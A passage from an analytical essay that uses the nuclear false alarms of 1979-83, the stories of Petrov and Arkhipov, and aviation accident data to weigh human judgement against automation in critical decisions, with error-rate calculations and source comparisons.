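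Brown assured Carter that new restrictions on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Four months later, test data was presented as real on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a computer at a new radar site mistook a simulated target for a real one, and on 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Officers recognized both errors at missile display conferences, but the errors were easy to recognize because a general monitoring each exercise knew that simulated data was in use. NORAD eventually moved its testing to a separate facility, which cost $16 million.

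### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In mid-1980, a faulty 46-cent chip in the device that assembled the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the error, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending.

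The error first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, but nobody raised an alert. The events of 3 June lasted much longer. The times below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) and *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
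| 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

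Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer still raised the conference to a threat assessment. Hart and Goldwater explain this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the higher level also triggered precautions, and as a result another military aircraft, the Pacific Command's, took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

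NORAD then installed software to catch the error and returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce it. On 6 June the error came back, and SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles. The new software did not catch it immediately, but the officers recognized the warning as false within minutes. SAC still sent its crews to their aircraft again, and did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display, some 13 minutes after the conference had ended. This is a rare case in which people and an automated check faced the same fault, and the people did better. However, it is only one case, and the officers had seen the same fault three days earlier.

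The chip may not fully explain the false counts. Two of them, 9,000 missiles shown at the alternate centre on 28 May and six at the Pentagon on 6 June, contain no 2s. According to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again. The General Accounting Office blamed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 on faulty procedures and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages.

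To address these weaknesses, NORAD removed the missile counts from its line-check messages, added programs that compared each outgoing message with the original data, and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC's duty officers had been under orders to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack. Under the new rules, they generally had to compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data first. This check makes a needless alert less likely, but it could also use up some of the few minutes the bombers would have to escape a real attack.

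### What the officers did and what the design did

Brown told Carter that the November incident had demonstrated good judgement at every level. The officers correctly judged that there was no attack, but the design of the system made this much easier. Its most important safeguard was comparing data from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, because a meteor or reflection that causes a false reading on a satellite will seldom cause one on a radar at the same time.

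An example shows how much this can help. Suppose that satellites give 78 alarming false reports a year and radars 12, that each report lasts five minutes, and that they occur independently. A satellite report and a radar report overlap if they begin within five minutes of each other in either direction, which is a window of ten minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of overlaps is

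78 × 12 × 10 / 525,600 = 0.018 a year

or about one in 56 years. Either sensor alone would raise a false alarm every four days.

The calculation fails if one event affects both sensors. A real missile test does that, as in March 1980, and the Soviet Union ran 50 to 60 a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* also raises the danger of a test coinciding with an unrelated computer fault. If launches came at random times, the chance of at least one during the 32 minutes of the 3 June incident was about one in 300. Most tests flew in harmless directions, so the chance of one that could be mistaken for an attack was lower.

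In November and June, the errors arose in the computers that processed or transmitted the warning, not in the sensors. The safeguard worked because officers could see the sensor data separately. According to the Department of Defense, the duty officers knew from the beginning that the June alarms were probably false because the same display boards showed no sensor readings. A simple program could also have compared the warnings with the sensor data. A program that recognized an illogical sequence of missile counts, or asked staff at another post what they were seeing, would have been harder to write in advance. The officers' flexibility was an advantage in these tasks because nobody had foreseen the fault.

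The two-sensor rule was also weaker in a crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way, so if intelligence already pointed to war, a single false sensor report could be the second indication. In the example above, such a report comes every four days, so there would be about three in a 13-day crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. Blair added that in a crisis NORAD might even treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

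### What the counts say about error rates

The upper limit on the officers' error rate depends on what counts as a trial. If only wrongly convening a missile attack conference counts as a failure, there were none, and the exact 95 percent limits are as follows.

| What counts as a trial | Trials | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any missile display conference | 3,850 | 0.08% |
| A missile display conference on a possible threat | 147 | 2% |
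| A threat assessment conference | 4 | 53% |
| A threat assessment after a false display of a mass attack | 2 | 78% |

The first figure greatly overstates the officers' reliability, because most of the conferences dealt with events that no one was likely to mistake for an attack. The last two figures cover the cases that matter most, but there are so few of these cases that the officers could still be more likely than not to get the next one wrong. The 2 percent limit is the most useful of the four, but it is still loose, because at 98 possible threats a year, a 2 percent failure rate would produce about two unwarranted missile attack conferences a year. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) nevertheless recommended telling the public that human safeguards would catch all false alerts.

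The error rate also depends on what counts as a failure. If each of the four threat assessments counts as one, and all four began among the 147 possible threats, officers wrongly escalated 2.7 percent of the time, with an upper limit of about 6 percent. But Odom thought the March conference was prudent, and a commander who wanted the bombers to survive might have wanted more such conferences.

These figures measure people and equipment together, not human error alone, because the officers worked in groups and could telephone one another and see independent sensor data. Some warnings were much harder to recognise as false than others. The warnings were also not fully independent, since the officers on 6 June knew about the fault from 3 June. The count of false warnings is incomplete as well. NORAD estimated that computers or communications equipment transmitted false data two or three times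 a year, but nobody recorded these events before June 1980.

None of the 147 evaluations took place during an immediate nuclear crisis. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan objected that officials might have reacted more dangerously if tensions had been high or a Soviet test had coincided with a false alarm. The counts include no trials under those conditions, so the 2 percent limit does not apply to them.

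### A rule that would have had a perfect record

No real attack took place during those 18 months. The officer in the earlier example who dismissed every warning unread would have been right at all 3,850 conferences, including the four that led to a threat assessment. The counts alone are therefore no evidence that the real officers could recognize an attack.

Scott Alexander's *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) gives the example, quoted in thezvi's *Rock is Strong*, of a security guard at a building that burglars target once every decade or two. Whenever the guard checks a noise, it is the wind, so he adopts the rule that it is always the wind. The rule is almost never wrong, but the guard no longer contributes anything. Alexander argues that an expert who always applies such a rule could be replaced by an object with the rule written on it. He adds that several experts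 who rely on the same rule can appear to confirm one another. Similarly, agreement among four command posts would provide little evidence if all of them assumed that every warning was false.

If American officers had wrongly taken one possible threat in 20 as far as a missile attack conference, there would have been only about a one in 1,900 chance that none of the 147 possible threats would get that far. The counts are therefore good evidence that the officers were not very quick to believe a warning in peacetime, but they are not evidence that the officers would have believed a true one.

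The officers launched aircraft and started bomber engines, so they did not ignore every alarm. But SAC's order to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack, like a rule to dismiss every alarm, did not require them to tell real attacks from false alarms. Under that order, they would have responded the same way to a real attack, a computer fault and, as on 6 June, the recurrence of an error that NORAD was deliberately trying to reproduce.

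Some officials worried at the time that a real attack might be missed. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November incident of a disturbing complacency about false alerts. In June, Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data, but they could not answer this from their counts.

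The Soviet test launches provide a partial check on the sensors because they involved real missiles. If analysts had a complete independent list of the launches, they could calculate how many the satellites and radars missed. The conference counts cannot replace that list, because a launch that no sensor detected would not have led to a conference. Even if the sensors detected every launch, this would not show how reliably anyone could judge whether a launch was an attack.

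### Gaps in the public record

The American counts cover only a few years, and the sources do not fully agree. Barrett and colleagues cite between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, and either zero or two threat assessments a year. But *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978), a memo of 21 June 1978, describes that day's threat assessment call as the third of the year. A computer mistake caused the call, which lasted seven minutes.

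No comparable public series exists after 1983, but Charles Bowsher, the head of the General Accounting Office, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985) that false alarms had continued. NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts still processed some data differently, so they could produce different assessments from the same information. The Air Force had known about this since 1980 but had resolved only about half of the differences.

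The Soviet record is even less complete. Barrett and colleagues list just two comparable incidents, a false satellite warning in 1983 and an alarm over a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Without a count of lesser alarms, it is impossible to know whether a Soviet duty officer dismissed one false warning in a career or one every week.

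## Accounts of individuals who are said to have prevented nuclear war

There are no public counts of Soviet false alarms, so the case for the judgement of Soviet officers rests on stories about individuals. Journalists and campaigners credit Stanislav Petrov and Vasily Arkhipov with saving the world. These stories matter to the dispute over AI because they come from periods of high tension, which the American counts do not cover. But it is hard to check whether either man prevented a nuclear war, because that depends on what would have happened if he had acted differently.

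### What a claimed save has to show

A save is an occasion when a link prevented a catastrophe. To say that a particular person saved the world is to claim both that catastrophe would have followed if they had acted otherwise and that a typical replacement, human or machine, would have acted otherwise. If almost anyone in the same post would have made the same choice, the credit belongs to the training and procedures rather than the individual.

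Both claims can be partly true. Let r be the chance that a replacement would have made the wrong decision, and w the chance that this decision would have led to war. Having the person there instead of the replacement then lowered the chance of war by

r × w

Suppose a person did not pass on a false warning, that half of all possible replacements would have passed it on, and that three higher levels of command would each independently have believed it one time in ten. The person's decision then lowered the chance of war by one in 2,000. If each level would have believed the warning half the time, the decision lowered the chance by one in 16. The decision is the same in both cases, so a description of it alone cannot show how much it mattered.

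A spy case from 1962 shows how an account of averted nuclear war can fail this test. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study of 13 incidents for the London institute Chatham House, describes a code that the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky was to use to warn his British and American handlers of an imminent attack. He was to telephone twice, one minute apart, and blow three short breaths each time. The calls came after the Soviet authorities had arrested him. Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, guessed correctly that the code was no longer secret and did not alert London. The study cites this as an example of individual judgement averting a nuclear crisis. Yet it also reports that Penkovsky's CIA handler, in effect a replacement for Cowell who acted differently, did pass the warning on. The handler's superiors only made further checks, and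 no war followed.

### What Petrov saw and reported

On the night of 25 to 26 September 1983, Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, the centre near Moscow that monitored the Soviet early-warning satellites. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), one of nine satellites signalled that a missile had taken off from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and then reported four more. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) recounts that the computer rated the launch report as highly reliable and that the warning on the wall changed from a launch to a missile attack. More than 30 computer checks confirmed the attack, according to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*. Some 120 technicians and officers jumped up and looked towards Petrov, and he told them over an intercom to get back to work.

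Petrov then called his superiors and reported a false alarm. He later gave several reasons. His training had taught him that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Neither the ground radars nor the telescopes had confirmed the launches. The satellite system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. But he was not certain, and in The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999), an early account in English, he attributed the decision partly to instinct.

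The small number of missiles was good evidence of a false alarm. Suppose that one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles or fewer, while half of all malfunctions would show so few. Seeing five missiles would then make a real attack 50 times less likely relative to a malfunction. Even if tension were so high that one warning in 11 was real, the chance that this one was real would fall to about one in 500. A program could do the same calculation, but someone would have to supply the figure of one in 100. Petrov judged a small first strike unlikely because of Soviet assumptions about American strategy, and an attacker who understood those assumptions could have opened with a few missiles aimed at command posts.

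The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence at the time, because the radars could detect a missile only after it rose above the horizon. Lewis and colleagues report that it would take another 15 to 20 minutes to become clear whether Petrov was right. Investigators eventually found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as launches, and engineers rewrote the program to filter out such reflections.

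Accounts differ on how Petrov's superiors responded. Messmer writes that they reprimanded him for not following protocol. According to Russia Matters, Petrov recalled that the commander of the missile-defence forces, Yuri Votintsev, first praised him, and that investigators then criticised him for not writing down the details during the incident. The computer had already sent the alert to the General Staff automatically, although some retellings say that Petrov withheld it. Withholding it would have kept other people from checking his judgement, which reporting his doubts did not do.

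### Would Petrov's mistake have led to war?

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, thinks the alarm would not have led to a launch. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. At least three further levels would have assessed the alarm before any decision to act: the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces, and the General Staff. False alarms were fairly common, and there were procedures for verifying them. Podvig is certain that someone at these levels would have recognized the error.

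Podvig also argues that the popular version wrongly assumes the Soviet Union was ready to launch its missiles on a warning alone. Soviet planners had organised their forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived. If the leaders had believed the warning, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order later. They would have had to wait for nuclear detonations on Soviet soil before giving the order itself. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was developing the ability to launch while an attack was still under way, but he thinks that too would have required detonations first.

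Others stress how dangerous the period was. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, believed that the entire Soviet system, not just its leaders, had come to expect an attack and was prepared to retaliate very quickly. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing 269 people. The National Security Archive (2018) argues that the war scare of 1983 was real, citing Soviet military reactions to NATO exercises and a KGB programme in which agents' main objective was to report on Western plans for a first strike. Soviet witnesses disagree about whether there was a war scare. Lewis and colleagues quote General Andrian Danilevich, who worked at the General Staff's headquarters and denied that there was ever a war scare there.

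Tension would have made senior officers more likely to believe a false warning, but that does not mean they would have launched before any bombs fell. Podvig's argument is stronger on that point because it rests on how Soviet forces were organised. But he is too certain that someone would have caught the error. The higher levels had Petrov's assessment that the alarm was false, so their behaviour does not show what they would have done if he had confirmed the warning. Leaders can also depart from plans, and a preliminary command might have alarmed the United States if American intelligence had detected it.

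Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or stayed silent, and that Petrov did not know either. He also thinks Petrov's decision took courage, because the system's designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the signals. Petrov may well have reduced the risk of war, but the available evidence does not support the claim that he prevented one.

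### Would someone else have decided differently?

Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, argues that only Petrov's willingness to question the system averted catastrophe. Petrov was an unusual duty officer because he was deputy head of the department responsible for the system's algorithms and took regular shifts at the centre to stay familiar with it. Lewis and colleagues believe that he could analyse the data in ways that regular operators were not trained to.

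Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm was that a real attack would be much larger. He had learned this in briefings that other officers had probably received too. There is no public record of how his colleagues handled other false alarms, which would be the natural comparison. Petrov said that foreigners exaggerated his heroism and that he had been in the right place at the right moment.

Whether a machine would have rejected the false alarm depends on its design. The computer at Serpukhov-15 wrongly reported an attack, but a program that required radar confirmation, or that treated fewer than ten missiles as a probable fault, would have rejected the same signals. It would also have rejected or delayed a correct warning of a small attack, as Petrov would have by the same reasoning.

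### Arkhipov and submarine B-59

The second famous case took place on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when American warships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and they dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of this signal, but that the Soviet submarine commanders say they never received it. B-59's batteries were nearly flat, the temperature in its compartments had reached 45 to 50°C, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow.

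When the story became widely known in 2002, Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", which he called the sound bite, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Arkhipov was the chief of staff of the submarine brigade and was aboard B-59. The surviving accounts differ on what he did.

The best-known account of what happened on the submarine B-59 comes from Vadim Orlov, who led its radio-intercept group, in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. Arkhipov (1997) gives a very different account in *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The National Security Archive (2022) compares these with the commanders' original report and with an interview with Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another submarine in the brigade.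 The magazine Peace News adds the recollections of B-59's torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko, and its navigator, Viktor Mikhailov, as retold by the historian Serhii Plokhy.

| Account | Date | Position of the witness | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders' draft report | December 1962 | Officers of the brigade | No mention of any incident on B-59 |
| Orlov | 1995 and 2002 | Inside B-59 | While submerged, Savitsky ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and surfaced |
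| Arkhipov | 1997 | On the conning tower | After surfacing, an aircraft's searchlights blinded Savitsky, who could not give any orders; it then became clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine |
| Ketov | 2012 | On another submarine | After surfacing, Savitsky ordered a dive and the torpedo readied, but a signals officer blocked the stairway and Arkhipov called Savitsky back |
| Leonenko and Mikhailov | Later recollections | Inside B-59 | Savitsky gave the order while submerged; in the retelling he gave it again after surfacing, until Arkhipov saw the Americans signalling an apology and stopped him |

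These accounts are hard to reconcile. In Ketov's version, Savitsky never got down the stairway and his order never reached the torpedo officer. In Peace News's version, Savitsky reached the control room and the signals officer behind him got stuck. The accounts also disagree about the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. Lewis and colleagues, relying on Orlov's account, credit him with helping to persuade Savitsky to surface, but The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) says that he had agreed to the order to fire.

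Arkhipov was the only witness who had been on the conning tower, and he never claimed to have stopped a nuclear launch. But he had reasons to keep quiet. He was presenting the navy's public version of events, and he complained that the first press report was part of a plot to discredit Soviet commanders. The other witnesses did not see the exchange on the tower and spoke more than 30 years later. Together, their accounts support at most that Savitsky probably ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and that Arkhipov probably helped to calm him.

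A captain can order a torpedo readied without deciding to fire it. Lewis and colleagues report that Nikolai Shumkov, the captain of submarine B-130, also ordered torpedoes readied, mainly because he feared that his political officer would otherwise report him for reluctance. They also report that firing B-59's nuclear torpedo required the agreement of three senior officers. It is also uncertain whether destroying American warships would have led to general nuclear war. In *The Danger of False Peril*, Stigler (2016) asks how serious the threat was and reports that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the crisis at between one in three and even.

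Still, war was much closer than in Petrov's case, because no headquarters had to approve the launch and nobody outside the submarine could have stopped it. In *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, Savranskaya (2005) concludes from eyewitness interviews that such a chain of events at sea could have started a global nuclear war.

The other submarines offer some evidence of what would have happened without Arkhipov. American forces also pursued B-130 and B-36 until they surfaced, and according to the commanders' report of December 1962, a torpedo was fired at B-36 and missed. Neither submarine had Arkhipov on board, and neither used its nuclear weapon. This suggests that ordinary captains could show restraint under similar pressure, but two cases are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 78 percent.

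### The call to Brzezinski

The accounts of Petrov and Arkhipov rely on memories recorded many years later. Historians can compare a story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with documents from the time, which gives some idea of how far such memories can be trusted.

In Lewis and colleagues' version, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, telephoned him at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980 to say that the Soviet Union had launched 220 missiles. In a second call, Odom put the number at 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski was due to wake the president, Odom called again to say that no other warning system had detected the missiles. Later in the same study, however, they place the story during the false alarm of November 1979 and suggest that Brzezinski's one-minute delay may have been crucial.

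The documents suggest that the story combines two false alarms. The jump from about 200 missiles to more than 2,000 resembles June 1980, when a faulty chip produced displays of 200 and then 2,020. But officials recorded that an aide woke Brzezinski after the simulated attack of November 1979. In a third false alarm, in October 1979, the Pentagon woke Odom at four in the morning with a report of a launch off Oregon. He told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive. The three alarms occurred within eight months and involved overlapping people and circumstances, so they would be easy to confuse.

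The date of the calls matters because it determines what other officers already knew. In both November and June, the command posts concluded within minutes that the warning was false. Without a reliable date and time for the calls, nobody can say whether Brzezinski's patience prevented anything or whether he was waiting for news that others already had. No comparable documents support the details of the B-59 story, such as who was standing on which part of the stairway.

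### Why some stories survive

Stories of people preventing disaster have a hero and a moment of decision. *The Man Who Saved the World*, by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, includes Petrov in a collection called "Heroes and Hiccups". A rule that prevents a launch without anyone making a brave choice is harder to turn into a story. If Podvig is right, the requirement to wait for detonations protected the world more reliably in 1983 than Petrov did, but few people have heard of it.

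Harmful human decisions also get less attention, even when they are part of the same events. On the day Arkhipov is said to have prevented nuclear war, two Soviet generals in Cuba had an American U-2 spy plane shot down without an order from Moscow. An officer on one of the destroyers pursuing B-59 recalled that his crew resented being limited to practice depth charges, and packed hand grenades into cardboard tubes so that they would explode near the submarine's hull. When another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory, the US Air Force sent up fighters carrying nuclear missiles, which a pilot could fire without anyone else's approval. The danger on B-59 came from Savitsky's order, not from a faulty machine.

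Lewis and colleagues attribute only three of the 13 incidents they list to technical faults or test data: the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the Soviet alarm of 1983. Most of the rest began with escalating conflicts, misunderstandings or failures of communication. They also describe how American airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber in 2007. Three groups were each supposed to verify what the missiles carried but did not follow the procedure, and the weapons were missing for 36 hours.

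Selective publicity can make human intervention look more beneficial than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that people's interventions help in 100 incidents and do harm in another 100. If half of the helpful interventions become famous but only one in 20 of the harmful ones does, the public will hear of 50 that helped and five that did harm. Intervention would then appear to help in ten out of 11 cases, although it helped in only half.

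Secrecy can also hide cases in which someone really did prevent nuclear war. Petrov's decision remained secret until the early 1990s, and he said that rewarding him would have meant blaming someone for the fault. B-59's commanders tried to keep their story quiet for almost 40 years. Lewis and colleagues warn that there may be many more cases than the ones they describe. The famous cases therefore cannot be used to calculate how often people help or harm.

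### Luck or prudence

Historians and policy analysts disagree about how to interpret the record of close calls as a whole. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals, often disobeying protocol, have "saved the day" several times. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the study, has since argued that experts become overconfident when they credit good management for outcomes that depended on luck.

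Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, rejects this view. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible and careful. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, similarly suggests that the world has arguably faced no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

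Both sides agree that people usually acted prudently, but disagree about how much depended on that prudence and whether it can be relied on. The number of incidents cannot settle either question. Even if all 49 of Tertrais's cases had been independent and equally severe tests of human judgement, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 6 percent per test. For the 13 cases in *Too Close for Comfort*, it would be 21 percent. These limits are consistent with either excellent judgement or a run of good luck.

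The more distant from war Tertrais's incidents were, the less they tested anyone's judgement, so they cannot fully support both his claim that the danger was small and his claim that people are reliable. Those who believe in luck also face a difficulty, because a close call averted by good judgement is some evidence that good judgement is common. To show that it was luck, they need evidence that the outcome depended on something nobody had planned, such as which officer was on duty. The best example is Arkhipov's presence on B-59, which The National Interest describes as a coincidence. On the other submarines, two officers could authorise a launch.

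### What follows for keeping people in the chain

The more exceptional Petrov was, the less his case supports relying on people in general. If most officers would have reported an attack, a warning centre staffed by ordinary officers would probably have failed that night. His case supports human judgement more broadly if most would have done what he did, but then it does not show that one man saved the world. People who cite Petrov in favour of human control often claim both that he alone saved the world and that his case supports relying on people in general.

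Petrov's case shows that a person can catch an error by using knowledge that the designers left out of the program. This is an advantage when a fault is unforeseen, but one success is not enough to estimate how often people manage it. His success also depended on understanding the software and knowing that it was immature. Operators at a future warning centre might lack that knowledge, and Kania warns that people who are used to trusting algorithms may be less willing to question them.

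The B-59 incident supports requiring several people to agree before anyone can use a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't compare people with machines, because no machine was making the judgement. The officers could easily have all made the same mistake, since they shared the heat, bad air and lack of news. A mechanical lock that required a code from Moscow would have stopped them from firing even if they had all wrongly agreed to, but it would also have stopped them if they had a valid order and no code.

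The right decision in both cases was to hold back, so neither case shows whether the same people would have recognized a real attack. The American counts have the same limitation.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's 1960 essay *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that accidents do not cause war but can trigger decisions that do, so governments should constrain those decisions as well as prevent accidents. Lewis and colleagues likewise recommend giving decision-makers more time. A rule against launching on a warning alone would give them more time whether a person or an AI system had made the error, and regardless of who was on duty.

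## Incidents in which people and automation shared control

The stories of Petrov and Arkhipov rest mainly on memory. Aircraft carry recorders, so investigators can establish in much more detail what the pilots and the automation each did before a crash. People who argue that automated aircraft would be safer often cite these investigations for the share of accidents caused by human error. That share is not an error rate, and it is little help in judging whether pilots make flying safer or more dangerous.

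### How investigators assign causes

After a crash, investigators reconstruct the sequence of events from the wreckage and recordings. In the United States they then name a probable cause and any contributing factors. Estimates of how often pilots are to blame vary widely. A research slide from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, gives pilot error as a primary factor in 66 to 75 percent of all accidents. *HC2AS* (Smith, 2018), a mailing-list message from a NASA researcher, mentions figures of 40 to 70 percent for human error in fatal accidents.

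Some of this variation comes from investigators' judgement about how far back to trace the causes. If a pilot at an airline that has cut its training misreads a badly laid-out display, an investigator could blame the pilot, the airline or the display's manufacturer. In a NASA study, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) note that investigators often reconstruct causes rather than find them, and may trace them back only until the resources for analysis run out. According to an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, findings of probable cause also often obscure the root causes, because every accident has several.

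The share of accidents attributed to human error would not measure how often people err, even if investigators always agreed on the cause. An airline industry might have 50 accidents a decade from pilot error and 50 from equipment failure. If better engines cut the accidents from equipment failure to ten, the share from pilot error would rise from 50 to 83 percent, even though pilots made as many mistakes as before.

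An error rate needs a measure of exposure, in this case the number of departures. *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a slide presentation (Holbrook, 2019), reports that jets made 244 million departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80 percent of those accidents, it contributed to 310 of them, or about one per 790,000 departures. This rate is more useful than the 80 percent figure, but it still omits every equipment failure that pilots corrected.

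The omission has influenced plans for new aircraft. Uber argued in 2016 that its proposed air taxis should become fully autonomous as quickly as possible, because pilot error was a leading cause of deaths. Holbrook and colleagues object that this assumes pilots make flying less safe. They compare the reasoning to a mistake that the statistician Abraham Wald corrected in the Second World War, when the military planned to armour bombers where returning aircraft had bullet holes. Wald pointed out that the aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back.

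### Counting what pilots correct

The best-known attempt to fill this gap starts with PARC/CAST (2013), a report on cockpit automation by a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers. The group obtained data from 9,155 ordinary flights that trained observers had watched from the cockpit. On 20 percent of them, the observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat, meaning something that can complicate a flight and may reduce its safety margins.

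Holbrook applied this percentage to all 244 million departures in what the slides call a thought experiment.

| | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention or error | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Neither | 195,199,690 | 78 |

BALPA, the British pilots' union, cites the ratio of the two figures in the top row. It says that other pilots intervene about 157,000 times to keep flights safe for every pilot error that contributes to an accident. It adds that the true number is probably far higher, because this one covers only malfunctions. Pilots also deal with changes of route and with bad weather, which the observers recorded on almost 60 percent of flights.

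The 20 percent figure is not broken down by severity, and later sources have changed its meaning. PARC/CAST counted malfunctions that posed a threat. Holbrook and colleagues describe them as "requiring flight crew intervention", and BALPA describes them as interventions that keep flights safe. Many of the malfunctions may have been trivial. Klinect's *LOSA Data Analysis*, a presentation on the same observation method, counts as aircraft threats some items from the minimum equipment list, which sets out what an aircraft may legally depart without.

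Correcting a malfunction also does not necessarily prevent an accident. The pilots' record depends on how many of the 48.8 million malfunctions would otherwise have ended in one. If it was one in 10,000, pilots prevented about 4,900 accidents and contributed to 310. If it was one in a million, they prevented 49. The figure of 157,000 is therefore best understood as a break-even point. Pilots prevented more accidents than they contributed to only if more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have caused one, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The calculation also compares pilots with no response at all, whereas an automated replacement would handle some of the malfunctions itself.

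*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the FAA, analyses 14 accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. These accidents show what pilots can do when no checklist fits, but they were chosen for their outcome, so they can't be used to calculate how often pilots succeed. In the most famous rescue, an airliner lost both engines over New York in 2009 and its captain landed on the Hudson River. American investigators found that the aircraft's automatic protection against raising the nose too far had also helped.

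A bad decision can also end well. Airlines generally tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. In the observers' data, pilots did so in only 3 percent of unstable approaches. They landed safely in the other 97 percent, although in about a tenth of all unstable approaches they exceeded some limit, for example by landing slightly long. Counting those landings as successes would reward crews for ignoring a safety rule.

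Two methods come closer to a usable rate. Klinect's observers count both the threats and the ones that crews mishandle. At one airline, 61 percent of flights involved a threat from air traffic control, such as a difficult instruction. Of these threats, 8 percent led to a crew error, compared with an average of 14 percent across the archive. Holbrook's team looked for corrections in recorded flight data. They used 1,000 flights, half of which had been too fast at 1,000 feet, to train an algorithm to predict the excess speed from earlier conditions. They then found flights in which the same conditions had arisen but the pilot had acted in time, for instance by slowing the descent. Applied to a random sample of flights, this method could estimate how often pilots correct a developing problem.

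### Air France 447

Both approaches credit an action to either the pilot or the machine, which is difficult when the error arises as one hands control to the other. PARC/CAST reviewed 26 accidents involving systems that manage an aircraft's flight path. Pilots made manual flying errors in more than 60 percent of them, often along with difficulty taking over from automation. In 54 percent, the pilots were "out of the control loop" and unprepared to take over. However, the same was true in 50 percent of 20 major incidents that did not become accidents, so this condition alone does not explain why some flights crashed.

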